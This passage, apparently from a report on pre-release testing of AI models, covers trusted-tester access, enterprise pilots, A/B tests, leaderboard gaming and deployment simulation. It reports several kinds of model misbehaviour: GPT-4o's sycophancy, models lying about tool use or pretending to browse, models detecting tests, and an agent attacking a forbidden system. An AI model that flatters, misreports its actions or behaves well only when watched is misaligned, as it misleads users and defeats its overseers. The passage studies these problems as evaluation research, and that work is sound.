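A hospital or small software company that isn't on the list of trusted testers has to defend itself with an older model. If attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, the restriction puts only the people who complied with it at a disadvantage. Experts may be excluded too, since some AI control researchers already complain that cyber safeguards hold up their work. So may whole countries. In early June, export controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models.

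The best reply to this complaint is that defenders share most of their software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a hospital gets the repair in its next update, even if it never used the model that found the flaw. The reply is weaker for software that only one organisation uses, and for organisations that install updates slowly. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixed, so slow updaters may be in more danger for a few weeks than before.

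Developers can also widen access to older models while restricting new ones. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, it gave all Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rated one risk level lower. This shortens the wait for vetted organisations but doesn't help others.

Critics of the GPT-5.6 Sol preview objected to how people got onto the list. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the government's recent actions "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, sees an informal regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Critics warn that with no published criteria and no appeal, a government could favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to security.

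OpenAI answered that a short restriction was the strongest path to wider availability in the coming weeks. The public release 13 days later bears this out for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the answer doesn't fit models that stay restricted, such as Claude Mythos Preview, and the critics have the better case for those. A developer that keeps a model to approved organisations for months should publish its criteria, decide on applications by a fixed deadline, give reasons when it refuses, and reserve places for small defenders such as hospitals and water companies. Publishing the criteria would probably help only a few attackers pose as suitable applicants, because a long record of honest security work is hard to fake.

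### Which kind to invite

Power users resemble the most demanding part of the later public but have little in common with beginners. In August 2025, Mollick noted that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do, because they used whichever model ChatGPT gave them by default. Someone who regularly compares models won't show how those people cope with a new one. Power users know the risk and can tolerate losing an afternoon, but if they try an unreleased agent on a client's project, the client may not know about it. Their feedback is vivid, specific and often early enough to be useful, provided that the developer asks for it in private. They are under strong commercial pressure, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise. When several of them independently report the same serious fault, the developer should measure it and wait for the result before releasing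 the model.

Vetted partners resemble professional users in security and large organisations, and vetting is designed to exclude the people who would do the most harm. Partners can usually withstand harm because they have security staff and can isolate a model that misbehaves. If they use the model in live services, however, the harm can spread to their customers. They can give excellent feedback on blocked work, but they may not report other problems because doing so can reveal how they defend themselves. They may also avoid complaining for fear of losing early access, which gives them an advantage over competitors. Political pressure adds to this reluctance when a government comments on the list of partners. A developer should choose vetted partners first when a leak or an attack would be very damaging, but it should not treat a lack of complaints during the preview as evidence that the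 safeguards will hold against people it has not vetted.

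## Business customers in enterprise pilots

Firms in an ordinary enterprise pilot, unlike vetted partners, get a model early mainly because they have work for it and may pay for it later. They already know what a good result looks like in their own trade, and they often have records of how the previous model did on the same tasks.

### Four companies and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four customers tested a pre-production version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its release in February. Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers, Shopify makes software for online shops, and bolt.new and Lovable let people build apps by describing them. All four wanted to know where the model failed and whether they could offer it to their own users at launch.

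Harvey ran the model through BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark of legal work. The model scored 90.2%, making it the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, and got a perfect score on 40% of the tasks. A lawyer would still have had something to correct on the other 60%, where the model averaged about 84% if 90.2% is the average across all tasks. Harvey also asked experienced lawyers to try the model. One was impressed after a single query, which is much weaker evidence than the benchmark.

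A firm's benchmark can catch regressions, meaning tasks that a new model does worse than the old one, even when the developer's tests miss them. The benchmark's tasks resemble work that clients pay for, the firm has the old model's scores, and the developer has never seen the tasks, so it can't have trained the model on them. But the firm has to compare scores separately for each kind of task. Suppose a benchmark covers ten kinds equally, and a new model gains two points on nine of them and loses 15 on the tenth. Its average rises by 0.3 points, so a firm that looked only at the average would miss the regression.

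Testers at bolt.new set up a channel for the trial and held back their first impressions to avoid swaying one another. Any developer could ask its testers to do this, and it takes no extra work. Suppose each of three testers has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a model has become careless. If they judge independently, the chance that all three make the mistake is less than 1%. If two of them follow the first, the chance is 20%, and the developer receives what look like three independent reports that agree. By the end of the first day, the bolt.new team had put its observations and test apps into a shared document, so the testers could still build on each other's findings.

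Several testers gave Opus 4.6 problems that earlier models had failed to solve. One developer at bolt.new had a chart bug that the previous model had failed to fix in more than five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try: the program was sending eight searches at once to another company's service, and other requests were bypassing the rate limit. Such problems are a good test of progress, but they can't reveal a regression, because the old model had already failed to solve them. A firm should also repeat some tasks that the old model did well.

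Ben Lafferty, an engineer at Shopify, had the model translate a large software library from one programming language to another and check the result against the library's existing tests. People had written those tests before the model began, so he didn't have to rely on the model's own account of whether it had succeeded. However, the model also wrote the code that connected the tests to the new library, and a mistake there could make a bad translation pass. That code is short enough for a person to check.

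Another Shopify engineer, Paulo Arruda, asked the model to move something into a different menu. It did so and added many details he had not asked for, which delighted him. Someone else might call this a defect, especially if the additions changed a live shop. So developers should ask pilot firms to list everything the model did without being asked, including the things they liked.

### What a few days can't show

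Anthropic wrote this account to promote its model, and the page ends with a link to its sales team. Anthropic says that not all of the feedback was glowing, but it doesn't name any faults that the four companies found in Opus 4.6. The people quoted on the model's ability to fix bugs include bolt.new's vice-president of marketing. Lafferty said this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give. That may mean the model was very good, or that a few days were not enough to find its faults.

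Anthropic also says that early testers directly shape the version it ships, but gives no example of a change they caused. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that a repair within days is possible. However, a customer with only a few days of access would have almost no time to test the repaired version.

The four companies are also unusually good at testing models. They have engineers whose job is to compare models, and three of the companies mainly build software. Lovable's engineers do "vibe checks", in which they build apps with the new model to get a sense of where it is stronger and where it fails. One engineer gave it a side project about subway routes that earlier models had been unable to finish. A dentist using Lovable to make a booking page would describe the page differently than an engineer would, and might not notice that it stores patients' names insecurely. Firms test models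 for the products they sell, so nobody at these four had a reason to find out how the model talks to a grieving person.

Firms in a short pilot would also miss defects that take months to appear, such as code that works at first but becomes impossible to maintain. To learn about these, a developer could ask the same firms to report again after three and six months. Those reports would come too late for that release, but the developer could use them for the next one.

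A company that sells access to AI models wants to offer a new model on the day it is released, because it loses customers if a rival offers it first. It may therefore put up with a fault that it would otherwise want fixed. It also has a reason to look hard for serious faults, since its own users will complain to it first. Such firms will probably report whatever would embarrass them on launch day and let smaller problems wait. A developer can reduce the pressure by telling pilot firms that the release date depends on their findings, if that is true.

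### When the developer can't read the conversations

Many businesses won't let a developer read their prompts or the model's answers. Law firms, for example, have to protect their clients' secrets, and banks have to protect their customers' accounts. Under such strict data terms, the developer can't use the transcript review that worked so well in the invented example of bad family advice, so it learns about a defect only when the customer notices and reports it.

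In October 2026, Google Cloud began a private preview of OpenAI models for selected business customers. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale elsewhere, so the preview mainly tested a new way of supplying it, but its terms show what a developer can expect to see. According to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, Google promised to keep prompts and outputs within set boundaries and not to train foundation models on them, though this doesn't settle who may read them.

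Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as it stood in late November, says that Google logs prompts, files and responses for OpenAI's main models for up to 30 days by default. Automated tools run by Google and the model's developer search the logs for abuse, and authorised Google employees may read what the tools flag, as Google Cloud explains elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a contract customers must accept, limits this review to the "sole purpose" of safe and compliant use. The monitoring might therefore catch an employee who asks for malicious software, but it is not meant to catch a summary that leaves out a contract clause. Separate terms govern the data while a model is still a preview, so a pilot firm has to read both sets of terms.

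A customer can also ask for zero data retention, which OpenAI must approve for each project. Google Cloud then stores no prompts, files or responses, only technical records such as response times and the amount of text processed. These records might show that a model often stalls, but not that it gives a bank's customers the wrong interest rate. Help Net Security reported in October that zero data retention was still planned, so early participants may have had weaker privacy than later ones.

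Developers can require business customers to share data as a condition of access. For example, customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 through Google Cloud must let Google share their data with Anthropic, but only for abuse monitoring. A developer that also wants to use the data to look for ordinary faults needs separate permission.

A large part of the business market buys AI models through cloud companies. Amazon's and Google's cloud services brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a stock-market filing described in KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. When a customer buys through a cloud company, the developer may not know whom to ask about a fault.

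Admitting only firms that share everything would be a mistake, because it would exclude most hospitals, banks and law firms, whose work is among the hardest to imitate. These firms can review the conversations themselves. Google Cloud lets customers save requests and responses in their own database, although a firm that does so no longer has zero retention. An employee who finds a fault can replace the names and figures with invented ones, check that the fault still appears, and send that version to the developer. The developer should also ask how many conversations the firm reviewed, because finding no faults in only 12 would mean little.

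### Harm to the firm's own customers

A firm that joins a pilot accepts some risk, but its customers usually don't know there is a pilot. If an insurer's new model wrongly rejects a claim, the policyholder doesn't get money they are owed. The tests Anthropic describes mostly avoided this problem because they used test apps, an internal prototype and a side project. That made them safer but less realistic, since nobody outside the companies depended on the results.

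Contracts can stop business customers from exposing a preview to outsiders. The April 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bans customers from using previews for commercial or production purposes and from disclosing their output to third parties. But neither ban applies to certain listed models, including Gemini 3 Pro, when customers use them through Google's developer platform. These are among the previews businesses would most want to put into service.

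Contracts also decide who pays for legal claims. Google promises to cover certain claims against customers that use its models, but in its June 2026 list, Google Cloud limited this protection for Gemini to "generally available versions". A firm that uses a preview may therefore have to bear costs that Google would cover for the finished model. This risk gives the firm a reason to be careful, but it doesn't compensate a policyholder who never learns why their insurer rejected a claim.

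Human review gives outsiders more direct protection. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one letter out of 100, and an employee who reads them all catches 90% of the mistakes. A firm that sends 20,000 letters during the pilot would then harm about 20 people instead of 200. But reviewers may become less careful after reading hundreds of good letters. A firm can measure this by including a few letters with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

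Parallel running is safer still. The firm gives the new model the same cases as its existing process but acts only on the existing process's results. An insurer that handles 500 claims a day would have 10,000 pairs of decisions after 20 working days. If the model and the existing process disagreed on 3% of the claims, a specialist could examine those 300 and decide which was right. The insurer would also need to check some of the claims they agreed on, because both may make the same mistake.

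Running the new model alongside the old system, without acting on its answers, works well for claims and invoices, where each case ends in one decision. It works less well for conversations, because the customer replies to the old system's answer and never sees the new one's. An agent that sends emails or changes records must run on a copy of the firm's systems so that its actions don't take effect. Eventually, the firm has to let the model deal with real customers. It should start with a small share of them, tell them, and offer an easy way to reach a person. A clinic should ask patients for consent first, because they can't undo a wrong dose.

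### Access as a competitive lever

A pilot firm also has to consider what happens if it falls out with the developer. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that Windsurf had fewer than five days' notice and had never obtained direct access to the new Claude 4 models.

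Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic wanted lasting partnerships and was short of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the purchase. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for its full capacity, according to The American Bazaar.

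OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, another coding tool, two weeks after Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, and said it would supply no future models in the meantime. It also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra.

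Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%. The research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a "competitive instrument" and strengthened OpenAI's own Codex.

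OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to add Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. This fits OpenAI's stated reason, since a company worried about broken terms would ask for stronger ones. But OpenAI has not published the protections, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing. Both motives may have played a part.

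Neither dispute arose from a bad review, and a developer is entitled to refuse a rival or a customer it doesn't trust. The disputes affect pilots indirectly. Both customers faced losing access to new models, which is what a pilot offers, and other firms that build on these models can see that their own access depends on the developer's goodwill. A coding company may hesitate to report a fault publicly, or to show its hardest tasks to a developer that sells a competing tool. A pilot contract should list the grounds on which the developer may end access and require at least two months' notice, except in a security emergency. Even with such a contract, the customer should keep a second supplier.

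### Which firms to recruit

Pilot firms are the best stand-ins for later business users, but only for those in the same line of work. A developer that already has four software companies in its pilot will learn more from adding an insurer, a school office or a small builder than from adding another software company. It should include some firms with no AI specialists, since most later customers won't have any, and give them at least a month with the model.

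Firms in a pilot can tolerate a good deal of harm because they chose the trial and can go back to the old model. Their customers didn't choose it, so the new model should run alongside the old one or under human review before its decisions affect those customers. If a firm can't arrange either, the developer should give it the model only for internal work.

The quality of feedback varies more among business customers than in any other group. A firm with its own benchmark, expert reviewers and permission to share failed cases can show exactly what got worse in the new model. One that keeps everything private and reviews nothing provides revenue but hardly any information. Developers should settle what a firm will review and share before granting access, and should not count a firm that will do neither as a tester.

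Both sides are under strong commercial pressure, since the firm wants the model on launch day and the developer wants praise from the firm to use in its announcement. The developer should ask for the test results first and for a quotation only after the release. If a firm eager to launch says the new model is worse at the firm's work, the developer should investigate even if no other firm has noticed the problem, because such a report goes against the firm's own interest.

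## Random samples of ordinary users

Developers choose their employees, evaluators, trusted testers and pilot firms, and most of these people have also agreed to take part. Why they were chosen and why they agreed can both affect how they use a model and what they report. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing users at random. If every user of a product has the same 1% probability of getting the new model, the people who get it will resemble the rest in age, language, mood, purpose and even traits nobody has thought to measure, apart from differences due to luck.

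Statisticians can calculate how much a random sample is likely to differ from the full set of users by chance. Suppose a reviewer reads 100,000 conversations, each from a different randomly chosen user, and finds harmful advice in 50. The true rate among all users is very probably between 37 and 66 per 100,000. If the same 50 cases came from 100,000 volunteers, we couldn't use them to calculate the rate for everyone else, because we wouldn't know how the volunteers differ from other users.

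### How to run the test

The developer should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to one model. If someone switches between the old and new models from day to day, the developer can't learn how weeks of using either one would affect them. In products that remember earlier conversations, one model's answers can also influence the other's. When colleagues share a workspace, the developer should assign the whole workspace to one model.

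A sample with equal chances includes few people from small groups, so the developer should give those groups a higher chance and weight the results afterwards to correct for it. Suppose a product has 100 million users, of whom 500,000 write in a certain language. A 1% sample would include 5,000 of them. If the developer instead gives the new model to 10% of these speakers and 1% of everyone else, the sample would include 50,000 of them. To estimate the rate for all users, the developer counts each sampled speaker as ten people and each of the others as 100. If a defect occurs 40 times per 100,000 conversations in that language and 4 times elsewhere, and everyone is equally active, the true overall rate is 4.2 per 100,000. Without the weights, the developer would get 5.7.

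The same method works for rare uses if the developer can identify who is likely to have them. For example, the developer could give the new model to more of the people who have recently asked about tax.

The developer also needs a comparison group, chosen at random, that keeps the old model during the same weeks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved from week to week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks, which may account for some of the variation. Either way, a developer that compares this month's new model with last month's old one may mistake a seasonal change in how people use the model, such as during exams,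 for a defect in the new model.

Developers need large groups of users to detect rare defects. If the old model misbehaves in 5 conversations per 100,000 and the new one in 10, the developer needs about 470,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It also has to check all of them, which in practice means having another model review them.

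The test should last until the novelty wears off. People given a new model may play with it, or dislike it only because it is unfamiliar, so their first week is a poor guide to their second month. The developer can plot the weekly difference between the two groups and wait for it to level off. Four weeks seems a sensible minimum for testing a change in the model's personality. To detect defects that develop more slowly, the developer can keep a small random group on the old model for several months after the release. The developer should fix the test's length in advance, because a company that stops as soon as the results look good will often stop when they are good by chance. It should always be free to stop early if the model is causing harm.

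### Volunteers and public comparison sites

Public comparison sites seem cheaper than recruiting a random sample of ordinary people, but they don't control who takes part. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Hiding the names keeps voters from favoring a famous brand, and visitors bring new questions every day. The site decides which models each visitor sees, but its visitors are self-selected, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots are unusual. A vote on one exchange also can't show what happens over a month of use.

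Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that developers had also learned to exploit the site. They analysed about 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4.

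Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score that is typically off by ten points through luck, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The site can remove this inflation by scoring the winner again using only new votes. But a version that won because it was better at charming voters will keep its advantage, and ordinary users may not want that kind of charm.

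Developers can also train on what voters ask and prefer. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models on the site. They disclose that Cohere began the study after noticing that the site showed one of its models less often than rival models.

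LMArena, which operates the site, disputes parts of the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and puts the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as open source. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those whose developers publish only the weights, and the two shares add up to 38.6%. LMArena also says that a claim that private testing could add 100 points is based on numbers unrelated to Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, LMArena denies that submitting several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage.

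LMArena's main defence is that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. As Willison replied, developers can still submit dozens of models and quietly drop the losers. Singh and colleagues propose that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. These changes would make the ranking fairer, but the voters would still be volunteers choosing the answer they liked better.

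### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a random sample of users, but the results were misleading. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, along with sensitive topics such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length to see how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers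 and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the new model.

Some of the expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no test before launch measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' misgivings justified holding back an update with good results. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

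| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began giving the update to all users |
| Friday 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to a model that encouraged their worst impulses.

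### Why approval ratings missed the flattery

People tend to like flattery, so a test of whether they like a model will favour the flattering one. If users approve of flattering answers slightly more often, a test with 1,000 people might miss the difference, while a test with a million would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion that the flattering model was better.

In this case, the test was also too similar to the training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and it believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so users' approval showed that the training had worked but not that the model was good for people.

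The test was probably also too short, though OpenAI doesn't say how long it ran or how many people took part. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of the company's first post on the episode, OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, but a month later regret spending their savings on it.

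Random assignment was still the right method, because it gave OpenAI two comparable groups. But the test also needed a measure that didn't depend on users' approval. A separate model could have graded the answers in both groups for sycophancy. Anthropic measured a sycophancy rate of 9% in Claude's guidance conversations. If an update raised that rate to 12%, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 1,600 such conversations per version, which is very few for a product of ChatGPT's size.

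A few weeks later, a developer can also ask some users in both groups whether they acted on the model's advice and how it turned out. How much people use the model is a worse measure, since people who are becoming dependent on it also use it more.

OpenAI should have responded to the experts' vague complaint by reading transcripts. It had just run a test in which real people talked to the new model, so someone could have spent a day comparing the new model's answers with the old one's. The experts couldn't prove that anything was wrong, but their complaint was a good reason to delay the launch until the company had looked.

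### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI said that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could in future block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try some models before launch and give OpenAI direct feedback.

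OpenAI has since acted on the first promise at least once, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its actions to users. By 2026 it was also forecasting 20 kinds of misbehaviour before release. The list includes encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, which are close to what went wrong in April 2025, but it does not include ordinary flattery.

The promise of an alpha phase is harder to check. OpenAI said only that it planned one "in some cases", so a launch without one doesn't break the promise, and outsiders can't tell from a launch how the company recruited its early testers. OpenAI does listen to outside users early, as the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra before its release show. But writers and programmers with early access are not the ordinary users an open invitation might attract.

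An alpha phase would be useful if OpenAI ran it alongside the A/B test. Its members would be volunteers, so OpenAI couldn't use their experience to estimate a rate for all users. But they would know they were testing a model, and they could tell OpenAI that it had started agreeing with everything they said.

### Harm and consent

Even a 1% sample of a product's 500 million weekly users includes 5 million people, some of whom will be ill, grieving or going through a divorce. Most will not know they are in a test. They may have accepted terms of service that allow it, but few people read those, and accepting them isn't the same as agreeing to try an unproven model at a difficult time.

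The argument for testing without individual consent is that the alternative is often worse. Without the test, the developer would give the same model to everyone, also without their consent. This argument works only if a bad result can stop the release. It also can't justify testing a model the developer already has reason to think is harmful, so tests that involve no users should come first.

Developers could do more to inform people without ruining the sample. They could state plainly in the product that some users get new models early, let anyone opt out, label the new model and offer a button that restores the old one. If 5% of users opt out, the sample becomes a little less representative, but developers can estimate the effect by comparing those users' earlier use with everyone else's. After finding a serious defect, developers should tell everyone who had the faulty model, since some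 may still be acting on its advice.

Children should not be in the first random sample, but they are hard to exclude because developers often have to predict a user's age. People in distress are even harder to exclude, since someone who is well when the test begins may be in crisis a week later. When a conversation shows signs of crisis, the developer can pass it to the old model, whose faults the developer already knows. The developer then has to test the new model's behaviour with these people in some other way.

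OpenAI used difficult examples based on real conversations to test how GPT-6 Astra treats users under 18. The model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI cautions that these tests do not measure how often the problems occur in ordinary use. To learn that, a developer would eventually need a separate small, closely monitored release to teenagers, with their parents' consent.

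The EU AI Act's main rules on testing in "real world conditions" are in Article 60, which, as adopted in 2024, covers only certain high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, grade students or assess whether someone can repay a loan. A company that wants to test one on the public before selling it needs the national authority to approve its plan. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police work, and can leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

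A general chatbot is not normally one of these systems, so Article 60 would not usually apply to an A/B test like the one for GPT-4o. The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but Article 2(8) excludes tests in real-world conditions from that exemption. Data protection law also limits what the developer can do with the conversations. Still, the people most likely to be in an AI experiment have much weaker rights to refuse it than someone whose job application goes to an experimental screening tool. Chatbot developers could voluntarily adopt Article 60's right to leave and its special protection for vulnerable people.

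### The dispute over learning from public release

OpenAI argues that no set of tests can predict every problem, and that real use helps it find the subtle ones and learn what matters to people. Its best evidence is a change in how people used ChatGPT. The company says they had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, more than it had seen even a year earlier. A test designed in 2024 might reasonably have given that use little attention.

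Critics of this approach object that the company gets the knowledge while the public bears the harm. Rolling back the model doesn't restore a friendship that someone ended because the model's replies validated their anger. A company that wants to launch soon also has an incentive to believe that it learns from release.

The GPT-4o case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's tests and small sample of users missed the problem, which the company recognised within two days of giving everyone the update. But some of its experts had sensed the problem before the launch, so OpenAI could have learned the same thing without involving the public. The case is also a poor example of gradual release, since OpenAI went from a small test to its entire user base in about two days.

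On balance, OpenAI is right that some defects will appear only in public use, but as its critics say, this doesn't excuse missing the others. Learning from release is acceptable for defects that do limited harm and that a rollback can mostly repair, such as wordiness or misunderstanding slang. It is a bad way to find out whether a model encourages delusions or helps people attack computer networks. A developer that relies on release to find defects should also be able to show that it looked for them beforehand.

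### Deployment simulation

Deployment simulation lets a developer learn a good deal about real use without giving anyone the new model. The developer takes a random sample of conversations that people have already had with an older model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off just after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next answer, which no user sees.

Other models search these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, finalises the instructions a grading model will use to recognise each kind, and measures how often each occurs. It uses these rates as its forecast. After the release, it grades a sample of real answers in the same way and compares the two sets of rates. If the developer publishes both sets, outsiders can judge the forecast.

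The method also helps with models that detect tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whether conversations came from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in each set of conventional tests. The simulation would therefore give few clues to a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Deployment simulation raises a smaller consent problem, since it uses people's private conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

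### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, using conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The table shows seven of them, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
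| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was excellent, and a developer that saw it before launch could have delayed the release to fix the problem. The forecast for emotional reliance was poor. It suggested a slight improvement, but the observed rate was about two and a half times the previous model's. A forecast like that would have reassured OpenAI about the kind of defect that had embarrassed it in 2025.

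OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7.

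For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Where rates changed substantially, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about those cases, but nobody can tell before the release which they will be. The simulation is therefore better at warning of a change than at measuring a rate, and a developer should investigate its warnings but not treat a favourable forecast as proof of safety.

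OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release in March 2026, but replaced them in April after improving the method. The researchers had not yet looked at the observed rates, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. But anyone deciding on the release in March would have had only the earlier forecasts.

### The limits of old conversations and simulated tools

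Old conversations record how people used an older model. People ask a more capable model for different things and react to its answers in ways those conversations can't show. Williams and colleagues found that these changes in behavior mattered less than they had expected. Differences between the simulated and real systems caused most of the largest errors, and without those differences no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than about a factor of 2.5. But GPT-5.4 was a modest change from GPT-5.2, and the researchers warn that their results do not show how well the method would handle a sudden change in what a model can do.

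The simulation also covers only one answer at a time. Early experiments with longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments concerned how often a model misbehaves, not how a month of bad answers affects a person.

OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a defect at that rate would have occurred about 13,000 times a day.

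Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and websites that have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased agent repeat its work on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI instead uses a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model generates a plausible result using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to some services.

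Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable agent might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The simulated tools are also least reliable when the new agent does something the old one never tried, which may be when it is most dangerous.

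In OpenAI's later simulation of employee coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that this kind of improvement is much smaller than in OpenAI's purpose-built test of whether a model attacks a forbidden system, where the rate fell from 55.4% to zero. This comparison is a good argument for simulation, because ordinary tasks showed a more modest improvement than a test designed around one known incident.

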